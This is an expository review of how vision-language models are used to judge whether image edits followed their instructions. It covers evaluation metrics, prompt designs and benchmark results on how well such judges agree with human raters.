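# Reliability of Vision-Language Models as Judges of Whether an Image Edit Followed Its Instruction

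## What an edit judge is asked to do and how its reliability is measured

In instruction-based image editing, a model called the editor changes a source image according to a written instruction. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these instructions into 21 kinds. Some involve adding, removing or recolouring one object, while others change the whole picture, such as its style, weather or background. Others require counting or spatial reasoning, such as turning two balloons into three.

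*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka et al., 2025), a collection of edits with human annotations, includes a typical case. The source image shows a room with a carpet, a fridge and a yellow box with text on it. The instruction is "Let the floor be made of wood", and the edited image does have a wooden floor. But annotators who compared the two images also found five changes that the instruction didn't ask for: a new door, a fridge whose lower part had grown, a larger yellow box, a blank space where the box's text had been, and an image in place of some other text.

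To judge this edit correctly, a judge must find the floor in both images, check whether it went from carpet to wood, and look over the rest of the picture for changes nobody requested. Any of these steps can be hard. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (Chan and Allen, 2026) draws its test instructions from marketing and design work. One instruction is to swap the middle two drinks in a row, together with the text below them, so the judge must first work out which drinks those are. Another requires a blue that exactly matches the top of a perfume bottle, so a slightly different blue is a failure. All five examples printed in the paper end with the sentence "Keep everything else the same."

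People can do this checking, but Chan and Allen budget 20 seconds of a reviewer's time per image, or about 28 cents, which is more than it costs to make the image with any of the seven editors they tested. Developers therefore use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In the usual design, an image encoder turns each image into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a language model processes these along with the prompt and generates its answer piece by piece. A VLM judge receives the source image, the edited image, the instruction and a question, and returns a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two edits. The design does not force the model to compare the two images region by region.

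### The metrics that came before

Earlier automatic metrics measured how similar the edited image is to a second image. Pixel distance averages the difference in colour values between the two, either absolute (L1) or squared (L2). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. LPIPS and DINO similarity compare the internal features that a neural network computes from each image. If the second image is the source, the metric measures only how little the editor changed, and it penalises the requested change along with any others. If it is a reference image showing the correct result, someone has to supply it. *EdiVal-Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that an instruction usually has many acceptable results, of which the reference shows only one, and that references often come from older editing models and include their flaws.

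CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their captions close together in one vector space, brought text into the measurement. The simplest CLIP metric is the similarity between the edited image and a caption of the desired result. A refinement, directional similarity, asks whether the image moved in the same direction as the caption:

$$S = \cos\big(E_I(\text{edited}) - E_I(\text{source}),\; E_T(\text{target caption}) - E_T(\text{source caption})\big)$$

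Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observe in *ADIEE* that both versions take descriptions of pictures rather than edit instructions. Before the metric can assess "turn the horse into a zebra", someone must write "a photo of a horse" and "a photo of a zebra". Zang and colleagues add that such metrics cannot reliably verify counts or positions.

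In *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how often these metrics favor the wrong image. For each source image and instruction, they compared a hand-picked good edit, the unedited source image with random noise added, and a new image that a text-to-image model generated from the instruction alone. L2 distance ranked the noisy source image first in 83% of cases, DINO similarity in 98% and LPIPS in every case. CLIP similarity to the text instead ranked the newly generated image first in 83%. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, picked the good edit in 78%.

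*ADIEE* reports that real editors commonly fail by returning the source image unchanged, so the unedited image is a realistic opponent. *h-Edit* (2025) reports that methods that make no edit can match or beat successful ones even on CLIP similarity. This is probably because the edited attribute is often a small part of the caption, so a correct edit raises the score only a little, while any accidental change elsewhere lowers it a lot.

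On real outputs, the VLM's advantage was less consistent. Li and colleagues also took pairs of edits from different editors and counted how often each metric ordered the pair as human raters had. On local edits, GPT-4o matched the raters in 75% of pairs, against 70% for L2 and 45% for CLIP similarity. On edits to the whole image, CLIP similarity reached 82% and GPT-4o 73%. GPT-4o was also about 400 times slower than L2. The case for VLM judges therefore rested on the inputs they accept rather than on uniformly better agreement with people. They can take both images and the instruction itself, and they need no reference image or captions. Zang and colleagues trace the use of VLM judges to VIEScore, an early framework for prompting a general-purpose VLM to score edits, and report that later benchmarks adopted it widely.

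### Three aspects of a good edit

Judges usually have to rate more than whether the edit followed the instruction. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) ask each judge for three ratings from 1 to 10, covering qualities that most of the literature also separates. Instruction following is whether the editor made the requested change, on the right object and in the right way. Content preservation is whether everything the instruction did not mention stayed the same. Visual quality is whether the result looks clean and natural. Other schemes divide these qualities slightly differently. *EditVal* (2023) asked human raters about the edit itself and split preservation into two questions, one about the rest of the target object and one about the rest of the image.

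An editor can do well on one aspect of an edit and badly on another, and a single overall score would hide most of these differences. *EdiVal-Agent*, by Chen and colleagues, scored 16 editors using automated tools rather than human raters. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 carried out 73% of first instructions, slightly more than Google's Nano Banana at 71%. On content preservation, however, GPT-Image-1 scored 81 out of 100 and Nano Banana 94, and only one editor scored lower than GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 had the highest visual quality, because it tends to beautify the picture while editing it.

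Whether an edit followed its instruction often depends on content preservation. An editor told to remove the left lamp has not followed the instruction if it deletes both lamps. How strictly to read "followed" is a convention, and the choice can greatly change the results. By majority vote, Yosef and colleagues' annotators labelled 8% of 783 edits accurate and another 77% accurate but unexpected, meaning that the editor did what the instruction said but not as a user would expect. The success rate is 85% if both groups count and 8% if only the first does.

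### Accuracy and the base rate

If people have labelled every edit a success or a failure, a judge that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a failed edit that the judge calls a success, and the false acceptance rate is the share of failed edits that it accepts. A false rejection is a successful edit that the judge calls a failure, and the false rejection rate is the share of successful edits that it rejects. Raw accuracy is the share of all edits on which the judge matches the label. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on the successes and its accuracy on the failures.

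Raw accuracy is misleading when successes and failures are unequal in number. Suppose 85 of 100 edits succeed, as in the count above. A judge that says yes to every edit is 85% accurate, though it catches none of the failures. That is higher than the 80% accuracy of a judge that is right about 80% of the successes and 80% of the failures.

| | Always says yes | Right on 80% of each |
|---|---|---|
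| Successes accepted (of 85) | 85 | 68 |
| Failures rejected (of 15) | 0 | 12 |
| Raw accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 20% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 20% |

The judge that always answers yes doesn't need the images and accepts every failed edit, yet it still comes out ahead on raw accuracy. Its raw accuracy equals the success rate of the edits it assesses, which varies widely by source. Yosef and colleagues found success rates of about 85%, 62% and 52% for three sources of edits. Chan and Allen, using the majority vote of five raters, found rates from 34% to 83% across seven editors. Their own company makes the editor that scored 83%, and the next best reached 64%. Across those seven editors, an always-yes judge's raw accuracy would range from 34% to 83%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 50%.

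Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a second reason to prefer the balanced figure, which concerns judges that compare one model with another. Let $x$ be an editor's true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the judge accepts and $b$ its false acceptance rate. The success rate that the judge reports is

$$y = a\,x + b\,(1 - x)$$

so a true difference $\Delta x$ between two editors shows up as $\Delta y = (a - b)\,\Delta x$. The factor $a - b$, known as Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A judge that accepts 90% of successes and 40% of failures has a balanced accuracy of 75% and a J of 0.5. Given an editor that succeeds 85% of the time and another that succeeds 52% of the time, it would report 82.5% and 66%, and half of the real gap disappears. In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found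 the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, against 68% for raw accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so the size of that advantage should not be taken too literally.

The argument relies on a judge making errors at the same rate for every editor, which is doubtful for images because one editor may fail by doing nothing and another by doing slightly too much. Balanced accuracy corrects for how many edits failed but not for how they failed, so a false acceptance rate is hard to interpret without a description of the failures. *GoldiBench* (2026) created failures from photo-editing tasks by applying the correct edit at half or triple strength. Five open VLM judges accepted between 33% and 73% of these results. When two of the judges also saw the correct result, they still accepted 20–22% of the wrong-strength results, and now rejected 9% of the results that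 were exactly right.

Some studies report Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, which corrects agreement for chance. Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes and no. The always-yes judge gets a kappa of 0 because its agreement is no better than chance. But Collot and colleagues warn that kappa also shifts with the base rate. The second judge in the table has a kappa of 0.43 on these 100 edits, but with the same error rates it would have 0.60 on a set with 50 successes and 50 failures.

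### Scores, preferences and human disagreement

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict. Their reliability is usually measured by rank correlation, most often Spearman's, which converts the judge's scores and the human scores to ranks and correlates the two lists. It is 1 when both put the edits in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) gives recent figures from 200 edits, each scored by four people. The best judge, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 0.84 on whether the edit carried out what the instruction implied. On visual plausibility, the judge that aligned best with people reached 0.41.

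Rank correlation ignores how high or low the scores are. A judge that scores every edit one point higher than humans do has a perfect rank correlation with them, but it will pass many failed edits once someone sets a pass mark. *ImageEdit-R1* (2026) shows a milder version of this problem. On 100 edits, a VLM gave an average of 3.43 out of 4 for fulfilling the instruction, while three human annotators gave 2.84, although the two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. For preservation, the VLM scored lower than the annotators, at 2.26 against 2.73 out of 3. The paper describes the correlations as reasonably good alignment, which is fair for ranking edits but too generous for deciding whether any single edit passed.

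Pairwise accuracy is used when the judge sees two edits of the same source image and instruction and picks the better one. It is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the edit that people preferred. Guessing gives 50% if there are no ties. Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable here because pairs produce balanced labels by construction. Pairwise accuracy doesn't show whether either edit succeeded, since the judge picks the better edit even when both failed.

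All of these measures treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about edits. In the *EdiVal-Agent* study, annotators agreed with one another on 85.5% of judgements about instruction following. A judge can match the majority of several annotators more often than those annotators agree with one another, so this figure is not the upper limit for evaluation tools that Chen and colleagues take it to be. In *VETO* (2026), a study of ways to protect images against AI editing, five people each assessed the same 300 outputs, and pairs of them agreed 82.1% of the time on whether the edit had succeeded. A Gemini judge matched the majority of the five on 87.0% of the outputs.

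A judge can agree with a majority vote more often than two raters agree with each other, because the majority is more reliable than the individual raters. If each person were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, two people would agree on 82% of edits, while the majority of five would be right on about 99%. A judge as accurate as one person would then match the majority on roughly 89%. Real errors are not independent, because raters often misjudge the same ambiguous edits, so even a perfect judge would probably match the majority on fewer than 99%. Agreement between pairs of raters is better read as a sign of how hard the question is than as a limit on the judge. Agreement also depends on the base rate. Gemini's kappa of 0.60 in *VETO* implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about two thirds of the outputs.

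A judge that agrees with human raters on a benchmark can still change its verdict when the same edit comes with a note that other evaluators liked it. Huang and colleagues therefore measure two properties in addition to human agreement. Invariance is how little a judge's scores change when the experimenter adds a cue that doesn't affect the edit's quality. Stability is how often a judge's preference between two edits stays the same when their display order is swapped.

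## Asking the model directly for a score or a verdict

The simplest way to use a VLM as an edit judge is to show it the original and edited images with the instruction and ask how well the edit turned out. The model has to do all of the comparing itself, without separate steps to describe the images, locate the objects or measure the differences.

*Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation* (Liu, Weingord and colleagues, 2026) includes a full prompt of this kind. It casts the model as an expert evaluator and supplies the source image, the edited image and the instruction, in that order. Twelve questions follow, such as whether the edited image matches the instruction, whether every part of the instruction was carried out, and whether the regions outside the edit stayed the same. For each question, the judge must give a whole number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7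 (strongly agree) and a justification of 10 to 25 words that cites visible evidence. Answers must follow a fixed format so that a program can extract the numbers.

One step in the prompt is to compare the edited image with a "Ground Truth Image", but the judge receives no such image in this setting. The step is probably left over from a second version of the task, where the judge does get a reference image. Mistakes like this are easy to miss because the judge still returns twelve plausible numbers.

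The order of the score and its justification also matters. In this format, the score comes first. Because the model generates its answer one token at a time, the justification cannot influence the score and may only be a plausible explanation made up afterward. Asking for the justification first lets the score depend on it, though the justification can still be wrong about the image. The order matters less for a model such as GPT-5-mini, the judge that Liu and colleagues used, because it generates hidden reasoning before its visible answer.

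A judge that returns yes or no works the same way. A developer can also turn a score into a verdict by choosing a pass mark.

### Combining the parts into one score

Most direct judges rate several qualities, and someone has to decide how to combine them. VIEScore, which Ku, Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, queries the model twice. In the first query the model receives both images and the instruction. It rates from 0 to 10 how well the edit succeeded ($\alpha_1$) and how far the editor avoided changing too much ($\alpha_2$). In the second query it receives only the edited image and rates how natural the image looks ($\beta_1$) and how free it is of visible defects ($\beta_2$). The overall score is

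$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) \times \min(\beta_1, \beta_2)}$$

With sub-scores of 9 and 4 for the edit and 8 and 7 for the image, the overall score is $\sqrt{4 \times 7} \approx 5.3$, while a plain average would give 7. Taking the minimum keeps a strong sub-score from making up for a weak one, but it also makes the overall score sensitive to a single mistake. If the judge should have given a 9 instead of the 4, the overall score should have been 7.9.

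The VIEScore paper tested GPT-4o as a judge on seven image generation and editing tasks. The model's scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings, compared with 0.45 between human raters. GPT-4o did about as well as people on the generation tasks but did poorly on editing.

The benchmark in *ImgEdit* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) covers nine common kinds of edit, including adding, removing and replacing objects. Its judge scores instruction adherence, editing quality and detail preservation from 1 to 5, and the benchmark averages the three scores. The quality and preservation scores may not exceed the adherence score.

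That cap matters most when the editor returns the source image unchanged. Without it, an accurate judge would give the output 1 for adherence and 5 for each of the other two criteria, for an average of 3.7 out of 5. The cap lowers that average to 1. VIEScore also gives an unchanged image its lowest score, because an edit success of 0 makes the product 0.

Other schemes lack this protection. *ACE-LoRA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which teaches an editor new tasks one after another, adds a 1–5 score for instruction following to a 1–5 score for naturalness that also covers unwanted changes. An unchanged image could therefore earn 6 out of 10. Before training on the new tasks, the base editor averaged only 1.17 for following instructions to dress a person in a given garment, but its total was 4.60 because it averaged 3.43 for naturalness.

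### Asking an easier question

*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) hides the edit instruction from the judge because the instruction reveals which answer would count as success. GPT-4o first writes a multiple-choice question for each edit, with two to five options. For the instruction "change the mug to red", the question is "What color is the mug?" and the options are black, green, red and blue. GPT-4o then judges the edit by answering the question from the edited image alone, unless the question calls for a comparison with the source. The edit counts as correct if the answer matches the one the instruction implies. Offering several options is also meant to make lucky guesses less likely than with yes/no questions.

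As a check, Qian and colleagues asked the judge the questions about the unedited images. It chose the "correct" answer 17% of the time, so the test would pass about one in six edits from an editor that changed nothing. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and the rate is probably lower because the original state, such as the black mug, is usually one of the options.

One of the printed examples suggests how that can happen. The source image shows a dog and a ball on a lawn, and the instruction is to remove the ball. The question is what objects are visible on the lawn, and the expected answer is "A dog". But "A dog" is also true of the unedited image, as is "A ball". More generally, the question covers only one fact about the result, so an edit that turns a mug red as instructed still passes if it also turns the table red. Qian and colleagues measure content preservation separately,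 by comparing the pixels and CLIP features outside the edited object.

They also ran the test three times with GPT-4o set to give its most likely answer, and the scores typically varied by less than 0.3 percentage points. The judge is therefore repeatable, but it could be repeating the same errors. Changing the judge made more difference. On edits by GPT-Image-1, GPT-4o gave a success rate of 85% and Google's Gemini 2 Flash gave 82%. For object removal, the rates were 83% and 73%, so the judges must have disagreed on at least about one removal in ten.

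*Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025) makes the question easier in the opposite way, by giving the judge the answer. Its benchmark, RISEBench, has 360 tasks in which the instruction only implies the result, such as showing an ice cream after it has been in the sun or completing a maze. A judge that saw only the instruction would have to work out the solution before it could check the edit, so each task comes with a written description of the correct result or, where words would not be enough, a reference image. Two further questions cover preservation and visual quality, each with its own prompt and selection of images. Someone has to prepare every reference in advance, so the method suits a fixed benchmark much better than the edits users request. References also don't remove all errors, as the wrong-strength edits in *GoldiBench* showed.

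Six experts scored 100 randomly sampled outputs of two editors, GPT-4o-Image and Gemini-2.0-Flash, on the same 1–5 scales as the judge, GPT-4.1. For each score GPT-4.1 gave, the table shows the average human score, with the share of edits in brackets.

| Judge's score | Instruction following | Content preservation | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 (27%) | 2.6 (1%) | – (0%) |
| 2 | 2.2 (11%) | 3.3 (5%) | – (0%) |
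| 3 | 3.6 (10%) | 3.6 (13%) | 4.1 (12%) |
| 4 | 4.6 (13%) | 4.3 (9%) | 4.6 (9%) |
| 5 | 4.7 (39%) | 4.7 (61%) | 4.8 (79%) |

The published shares for content preservation add up to only 89%.

On instruction following, the judge and the experts agreed closely about clear failures. Edits that the judge scored 1 averaged 1.1 from the experts. But the experts rated edits that the judge scored 4 almost as highly as those it scored 5. RISEBench counts a task as solved only if the edit gets a 5 on every quality that applies, so a 4 for instruction following counts as a failure.

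The judge's low scores for preservation and visual quality were too harsh by the experts' standard. *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* suggests that the judge may examine the images more carefully than people do and find small differences they miss. But the judge could also be reporting differences that aren't there, and comparing the scores cannot show which explanation is right.

The average gap between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.5 points for instruction following, 0.7 for preservation and 0.4 for visual quality. According to the table, the experts' average score for visual quality was about 4.7, so a judge that gave every image a 5 without looking at it would have had a smaller average gap, about 0.3.

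The benchmark's successor, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, keeps the references but changes the question about visual quality. The judge now receives the source image and rates only the parts that the editor modified. If the source photograph was blurry and the editor left it that way, the blur should no longer count against the edit. For tasks that ask for something impossible, the judge must also ignore violations of physical laws.

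The successor's human study compared six judges, and their agreement with people on instruction following varied widely. The best judge's correlation with the human scores was 0.84. GPT-5 reached 0.74, while GPT-4.1, the judge from 2025, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B both reached only 0.64. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human scores by 0.88 points on average, compared with 0.5 in the earlier study. The tasks, rubrics and editors had all changed, so a judge's agreement with people on one benchmark doesn't carry over to the next, even when the benchmarks are closely related.

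On visual plausibility, the six judges' average gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.53 points. Each judge had a smaller gap there than on instruction following, but also a much weaker correlation, at 0.27 to 0.41. Plausibility is therefore what these judges assess best when measured by average gap, but worst when measured by correlation. The likely reason, as in the earlier study, is that most images look good and get high scores from everyone, which keeps the gaps small even if the judge can't tell which images look worse.

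### Splitting the score into factors

Liu and colleagues ask their twelve questions to address a different problem, that a single score doesn't show why an edit failed. In one of their examples, an editor was told to make a bird fold its wings. The judge gave the result 1 out of 7 both for matching the instruction and for carrying it out completely, 2 for texture, 5 for preserving the bird's identity and 7 for realistic scale. A developer learns more from these scores than from a single low one, provided each is right.

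Liu and colleagues took 100 source images and instructions from an existing dataset and had GPT-Image-1 make the edits. Twenty-five people rated 20 edits each, so that every edit had five raters. The researchers then compared the average human score with the judge's.

The paper reports strong alignment across all the factors, largely because the averages over many edits were close. Across all factors and edits, the judge's average was 6.24 and the human average was 5.65. But the judge's average was higher on all twelve factors, and some of the gaps were wide. When the instruction was to change the number of objects, people gave an average of 3.4 for matching the instruction and the judge gave 5.2. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people leaned towards rating these edits as failures, while the judge leaned towards rating them as successes.

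Agreement on individual edits was much weaker than the averages suggest. The study tried three versions of the prompt:

| Prompt | Same score | Correlation, all factors | Correlation, matching the instruction | Correct order of clearly different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence definitions, all factors at once | 33% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 44% |
| Rubric for every factor, all factors at once | 31% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 40% |
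| Separate prompt for each group of factors, with guidance on high and low scores | 30% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 52% |

The correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The last column covers only pairs of edits whose human scores differed by more than two points. These pairs should be easy to rank, but the judge put no more than about half of them in the right order. This figure may somewhat understate the judge's accuracy. Its scores cluster near the top of the scale, so it probably gave many pairs the same score, and the paper doesn't make clear whether ties counted as errors. Some factors also seem to have had very few pairs, since the results for realistic scale jump from 0% to 21% to 70% depending on the prompt.

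With the separate prompts, the correlation varied widely by factor. It was 0.59 for matching the instruction and 0.57 for completeness, but 0.15 for preserving identity and 0.09 for texture. So the judge was moderately informative about whether the edit followed its instruction, and close to uninformative about several of the finer qualities the twelve questions were meant to measure. Using only one editor may have lowered all of these figures, because its edits were mostly good and a correlation is hard to detect when most scores are similar.

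Dividing the work among separate prompts raised the correlations but slightly lowered the share of exact matches. Liu and colleagues preferred the version with a rubric for every factor because people who tried the three formats found the separate prompts too long to read. That is a reasonable way to choose a questionnaire for people, but a model has no trouble with a long text, and the chosen version came last on the clearly different pairs.

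### Lenient measures of agreement

The twelve-factor study also counted how often the judge came within one point of the human score. With the first prompt, this happened 79% of the time, even though the correlation for the same scores was only 0.25. Several studies of edit judges use this measure, which is easy to do well on.

If scores on a five-point scale count as agreeing when they are at most one point apart, 13 of the 25 possible pairs of judge and human scores agree. A judge and a human who both scored at random would therefore agree 52% of the time. A judge that ignores the images and always answers 4 agrees with every human score of 3, 4 or 5, so it reaches 85% agreement if people give at least a 3 to 85% of the edits.

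The rule also doesn't account for whether two scores fall on the same side of the passing threshold, which matters most for a verdict. If an edit passes with a score of 4 or more, a human score of 3 and a judge's score of 4 lead to opposite verdicts, but the rule counts them as a match. The same happens with a 4 and a 5 under RISEBench, which requires a 5 to pass.

*ACE-LoRA* tested Qwen3.5-plus as a judge on 90 edits, 15 for each of six specialised tasks. The prompts spelled out each task's conventions, since a general prompt can leave out rules that specialists take for granted. The study measured agreement with human experts in two ways. Following Ye and colleagues, it counted how often the judge's score was within one point of the experts' score. It also checked whether the judge and the experts agreed on which of two edits was better, which corrects some of the faults of the first measure.

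| Task | Instruction: within one point | Instruction: same order | Naturalness: within one point | Naturalness: same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing parts of a panorama | 48% | 68% | 87% | 96% |
| Changing what is in focus | 66% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| Changing the lighting | 82% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Changing text | 80% | 98% | 88% | 93% |
| Putting a garment on a person | 91% | 92% | 65% | 56% |
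| Showing the result of a physical or chemical process | 76% | 67% | 81% | 89% |
| Average | 74% | 82% | 81% | 85% |

The judge's agreement with the experts varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. For panoramas, its scores for instruction following were within one point of the experts' slightly less often than random scores would be. It still ordered 68% of the pairs as they did, so it may have been using the scale differently rather than guessing. On garments, the judge did well on instruction following, where it mainly has to check that the person is wearing the right item, but its ordering on naturalness was barely better than chance. For physical and chemical processes, 76% of its scores were within one point of the experts', but it ordered only two thirds of the pairs correctly. With 15 edits per task, all of these figures are rough, though a gap like the one between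 98% and 67% is probably not just noise.

Another lenient approach is to compare rankings of editors. Qian and colleagues had four people rate nine editors' results on 100 instructions, scoring each result from 0 to 3 for following the instruction and again for preservation. They then plotted each editor's average ratings against its score on the multiple-choice questions and found a clear upward trend. The paper gives correlations between 0.83 and 0.95, but those are for the preservation metrics, which compare pixels or image features and don't use a VLM judge.

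A trend across editors is weak evidence that a judge is reliable on single edits, because errors on individual edits can cancel out in an average. Suppose that a judge accepts 70% of successful edits and 40% of failed ones, and that the true success rates of three editors in the study equal their scores on the questions, which were 5%, 48% and 61%. By the formula in the previous section, the judge would accept 41.5%, 54.4% and 58.3% of their edits. This ranks the editors correctly, but the judge would misjudge about 34% to 40% of each editor's edits. Given enough edits, any judge that accepts successes more often than failures will rank the editors correctly, as long as its error rates are the same for all of them.

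The ranking is also easier to get right when the editors differ widely in quality, as these nine did. If they were similar, small differences in the judge's error rate from one editor to another could reverse the order. Agreement at the level of editors may be enough to tell a poor editor from a good one, but checking whether a particular edit succeeded requires agreement on single edits.

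## Comparing descriptions of the image before and after the edit

A developer can also have the VLM describe the images first and then base the verdict on the descriptions. In one version, the VLM captions the source and edited images separately, and a language model without access to the images compares the two captions with the instruction. In another, the VLM receives both images at once and writes a difference caption, which states what changed. If the instruction was to replace a carpet with a wooden floor, the edit passes when the first caption mentions a carpet and the second a wooden floor, or when the difference caption reports that change.

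The captions leave a written record, so when the judge wrongly rejects an edit, a person can read them to check whether the VLM missed the change or the language model misinterpreted the captions. But the later steps rely only on the captions. In the wooden-floor edit that Yosef and colleagues describe, the editor also added a door, and if neither caption mentions the door, no later step can detect it.

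Captions can also differ where the images don't. Suppose a model mentions a certain unchanged detail, such as a lamp in the corner, with probability $p$ each time it captions the room. If the two captions are independent, the chance that only one of them mentions the lamp is

$$2p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.7$, this happens 42% of the time, and the lamp then seems to have appeared or disappeared. A room with ten such details would produce about four false differences. The real number should be lower, because a model tends to caption near-identical images in similar ways. Longer captions are more likely to both include the main objects, but they also add minor details that the model mentions only some of the time, so they don't necessarily help.

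### Checking captions against the images

Describing in advance what the edited image should show is one way to avoid comparing two loosely worded captions. *From Scale to Speed* (2026), a paper on using extra computation during editing, includes a prompt for this. Given the source image and the instruction, a model captions both the original and the image that a perfect edit would produce. A judge could then check the real edited image against the second caption.

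Each caption may have at most 40 words, which is too few to list everything that should have stayed the same. The prompt also requires the second caption to describe only what is in the resulting scene, so "An apple..." is good and "An apple, no pear..." is bad. This lets some failed replacements and removals pass. If the instruction was to replace a pear with an apple, and the editor added the apple but left the pear, the caption "An apple on a table" would still be true of the image.

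*Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) checks both captions against both images, which closes this gap. The system starts with a captioned photo, replaces a word or phrase in the caption, and has an editor make the matching change in the photo. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, then decides separately whether each caption fits each image. For a good edit, the answers should be:

| | Source image | Edited image |
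|---|---|---|
| Original caption | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| New caption | Doesn't fit | Fits |

If the editor changed nothing, the original caption still fits the edited image, so the edit fails the check. An edit that leaves the pear in the image fails for the same reason, as long as the original caption mentioned the pear. An edit that adds an unrequested door still passes, because neither caption mentions the door.

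Requiring all four answers makes the check strict. If the VLM gets each answer right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will reject 19% of good edits but accept only 0.2% of unchanged images. That tradeoff is reasonable for building a dataset, where the developer can tolerate losing some good examples, but less reasonable for grading an editor. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that mistakenly detects an apple will probably get both questions about the edited image wrong.

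### How well models name what changed

Yosef and colleagues tested difference captions directly. They took 783 edits from the test set of MagicBrush, a dataset of photo edits with masks marking the area to change. About 36% of the edits added an object, 31% replaced one, 22% changed an attribute such as colour, and 7% removed something. Three crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test assessed each edit. Agreement averaged 80% to 86%, depending on the question.

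The workers also produced a reference list of differences for each edit. They started from an automatically generated caption of the main change, corrected it where necessary, and added any other differences they found. They listed six differences on average.

The VLMs then received the two images without the instruction. One prompt asked for the main difference, and GPT-4 decided whether the answer matched the main difference in the human caption. Another prompt asked for all the differences. To score these lists, the researchers broke each caption down into difference triplets of the form

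$$(\text{source object},\ \text{target object},\ \text{action})$$

where the action is, for example, add, remove or replace. Two triplets match if they have the same action and GPT-4o considers their objects similar. The comparison ignores attributes, so a brown vase can match a blue one.

Standard caption metrics count shared words, so they are a poor fit for this task. In one of the paper's examples, the editor removed a tree and added a flowerbed, but the generated caption says the editor added a tree and removed a flowerbed. It uses nearly the same words as the correct caption, so it scores 0.73 out of 1 on BLEU, a common word-overlap metric, even though none of its triplets match those of the correct caption.

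With $H$ as the set of human triplets and $M$ as the set of model triplets, the study defines two measures:

$$\text{Model Precision (MP)} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|} \times 100 \qquad \text{Hallucination Rate (HR)} = \frac{|M \setminus H|}{|M|} \times 100$$

MP is the percentage of the differences on the human list that the model found. Despite its name, it measures recall. HR is the percentage of the model's reported differences that match nothing on the human list, so precision in the usual sense is 100 minus HR.

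For the wooden-floor edit, the human list has six triplets, including (carpet floor, wooden floor, replace), (none, door, add) and (yellow box text, none, remove). GPT-4o reported only the first, so its MP is $1/6 \approx 16.7\%$ and its HR is $0/1 = 0\%$. A judge using this caption would correctly conclude that the floor had changed as requested, but wrongly conclude that nothing else had. MP therefore matters more for checking whether the edit preserved other content, while the main-difference test matters more for checking whether it followed the instruction.

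These are the results over all 783 edits:

| Model | Named the main change | MP | HR | Differences reported per edit | Reported no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 12% | 60% | 1.8 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38% | 12% | 58% | 1.5 | 0.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 31% | 8% | 67% | 1.0 | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 8% | 78% | 2.5 | 0.7% |
| InternVL3 | 26% | 7% | 87% | 3.1 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 24% | 8% | 75% | 1.5 | 6% |

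The best models found about one difference in eight. InternVL3 listed the most differences but had the highest hallucination rate (HR) and the lowest MP. Gemini-1.5 often reported no difference at all, including for the wooden floor. Mixing up the two images explains only a small part of the errors. Also accepting triplets with the source and target reversed raised GPT-4o's MP from 12% to 14% and lowered its HR from 60% to 56%.

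Removals were the hardest kind of edit and additions the easiest, with MP differing by a factor of up to 2.7. Pictures with more objects also led to more errors. MP was about three times as high on accurate edits as on inaccurate ones, and the descriptions were least complete for the failed edits. This is the most worrying result for a judge, because those are the edits it has to catch.

HR probably overstates how often the models invented differences, because it also counts real differences that the annotators missed. The main-difference results don't have this problem, but they are also poor. The same models did better when asked directly whether the edit was accurate, and the best scored 70%. When given both images and a finished difference caption, the best model, Gemini-1.5, scored only 66% at judging whether the caption was right, where guessing would give 50%. A second VLM call to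 check the first one's caption would therefore have caught only some of the errors.

### Newer models

These results are old for this field. The GPT and Gemini models were the versions available in August 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 came out in early 2025. The closest tests of 2026 models measure somewhat different things.

*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of similar images. The options for each question are the true difference, two plausible false ones, and "no difference". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.6% of the questions correctly, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 89.2%, and GPT-5.4 84.4%. Every pair contains a real difference, so ruling out "no difference" and guessing among the other three options would score 33%.

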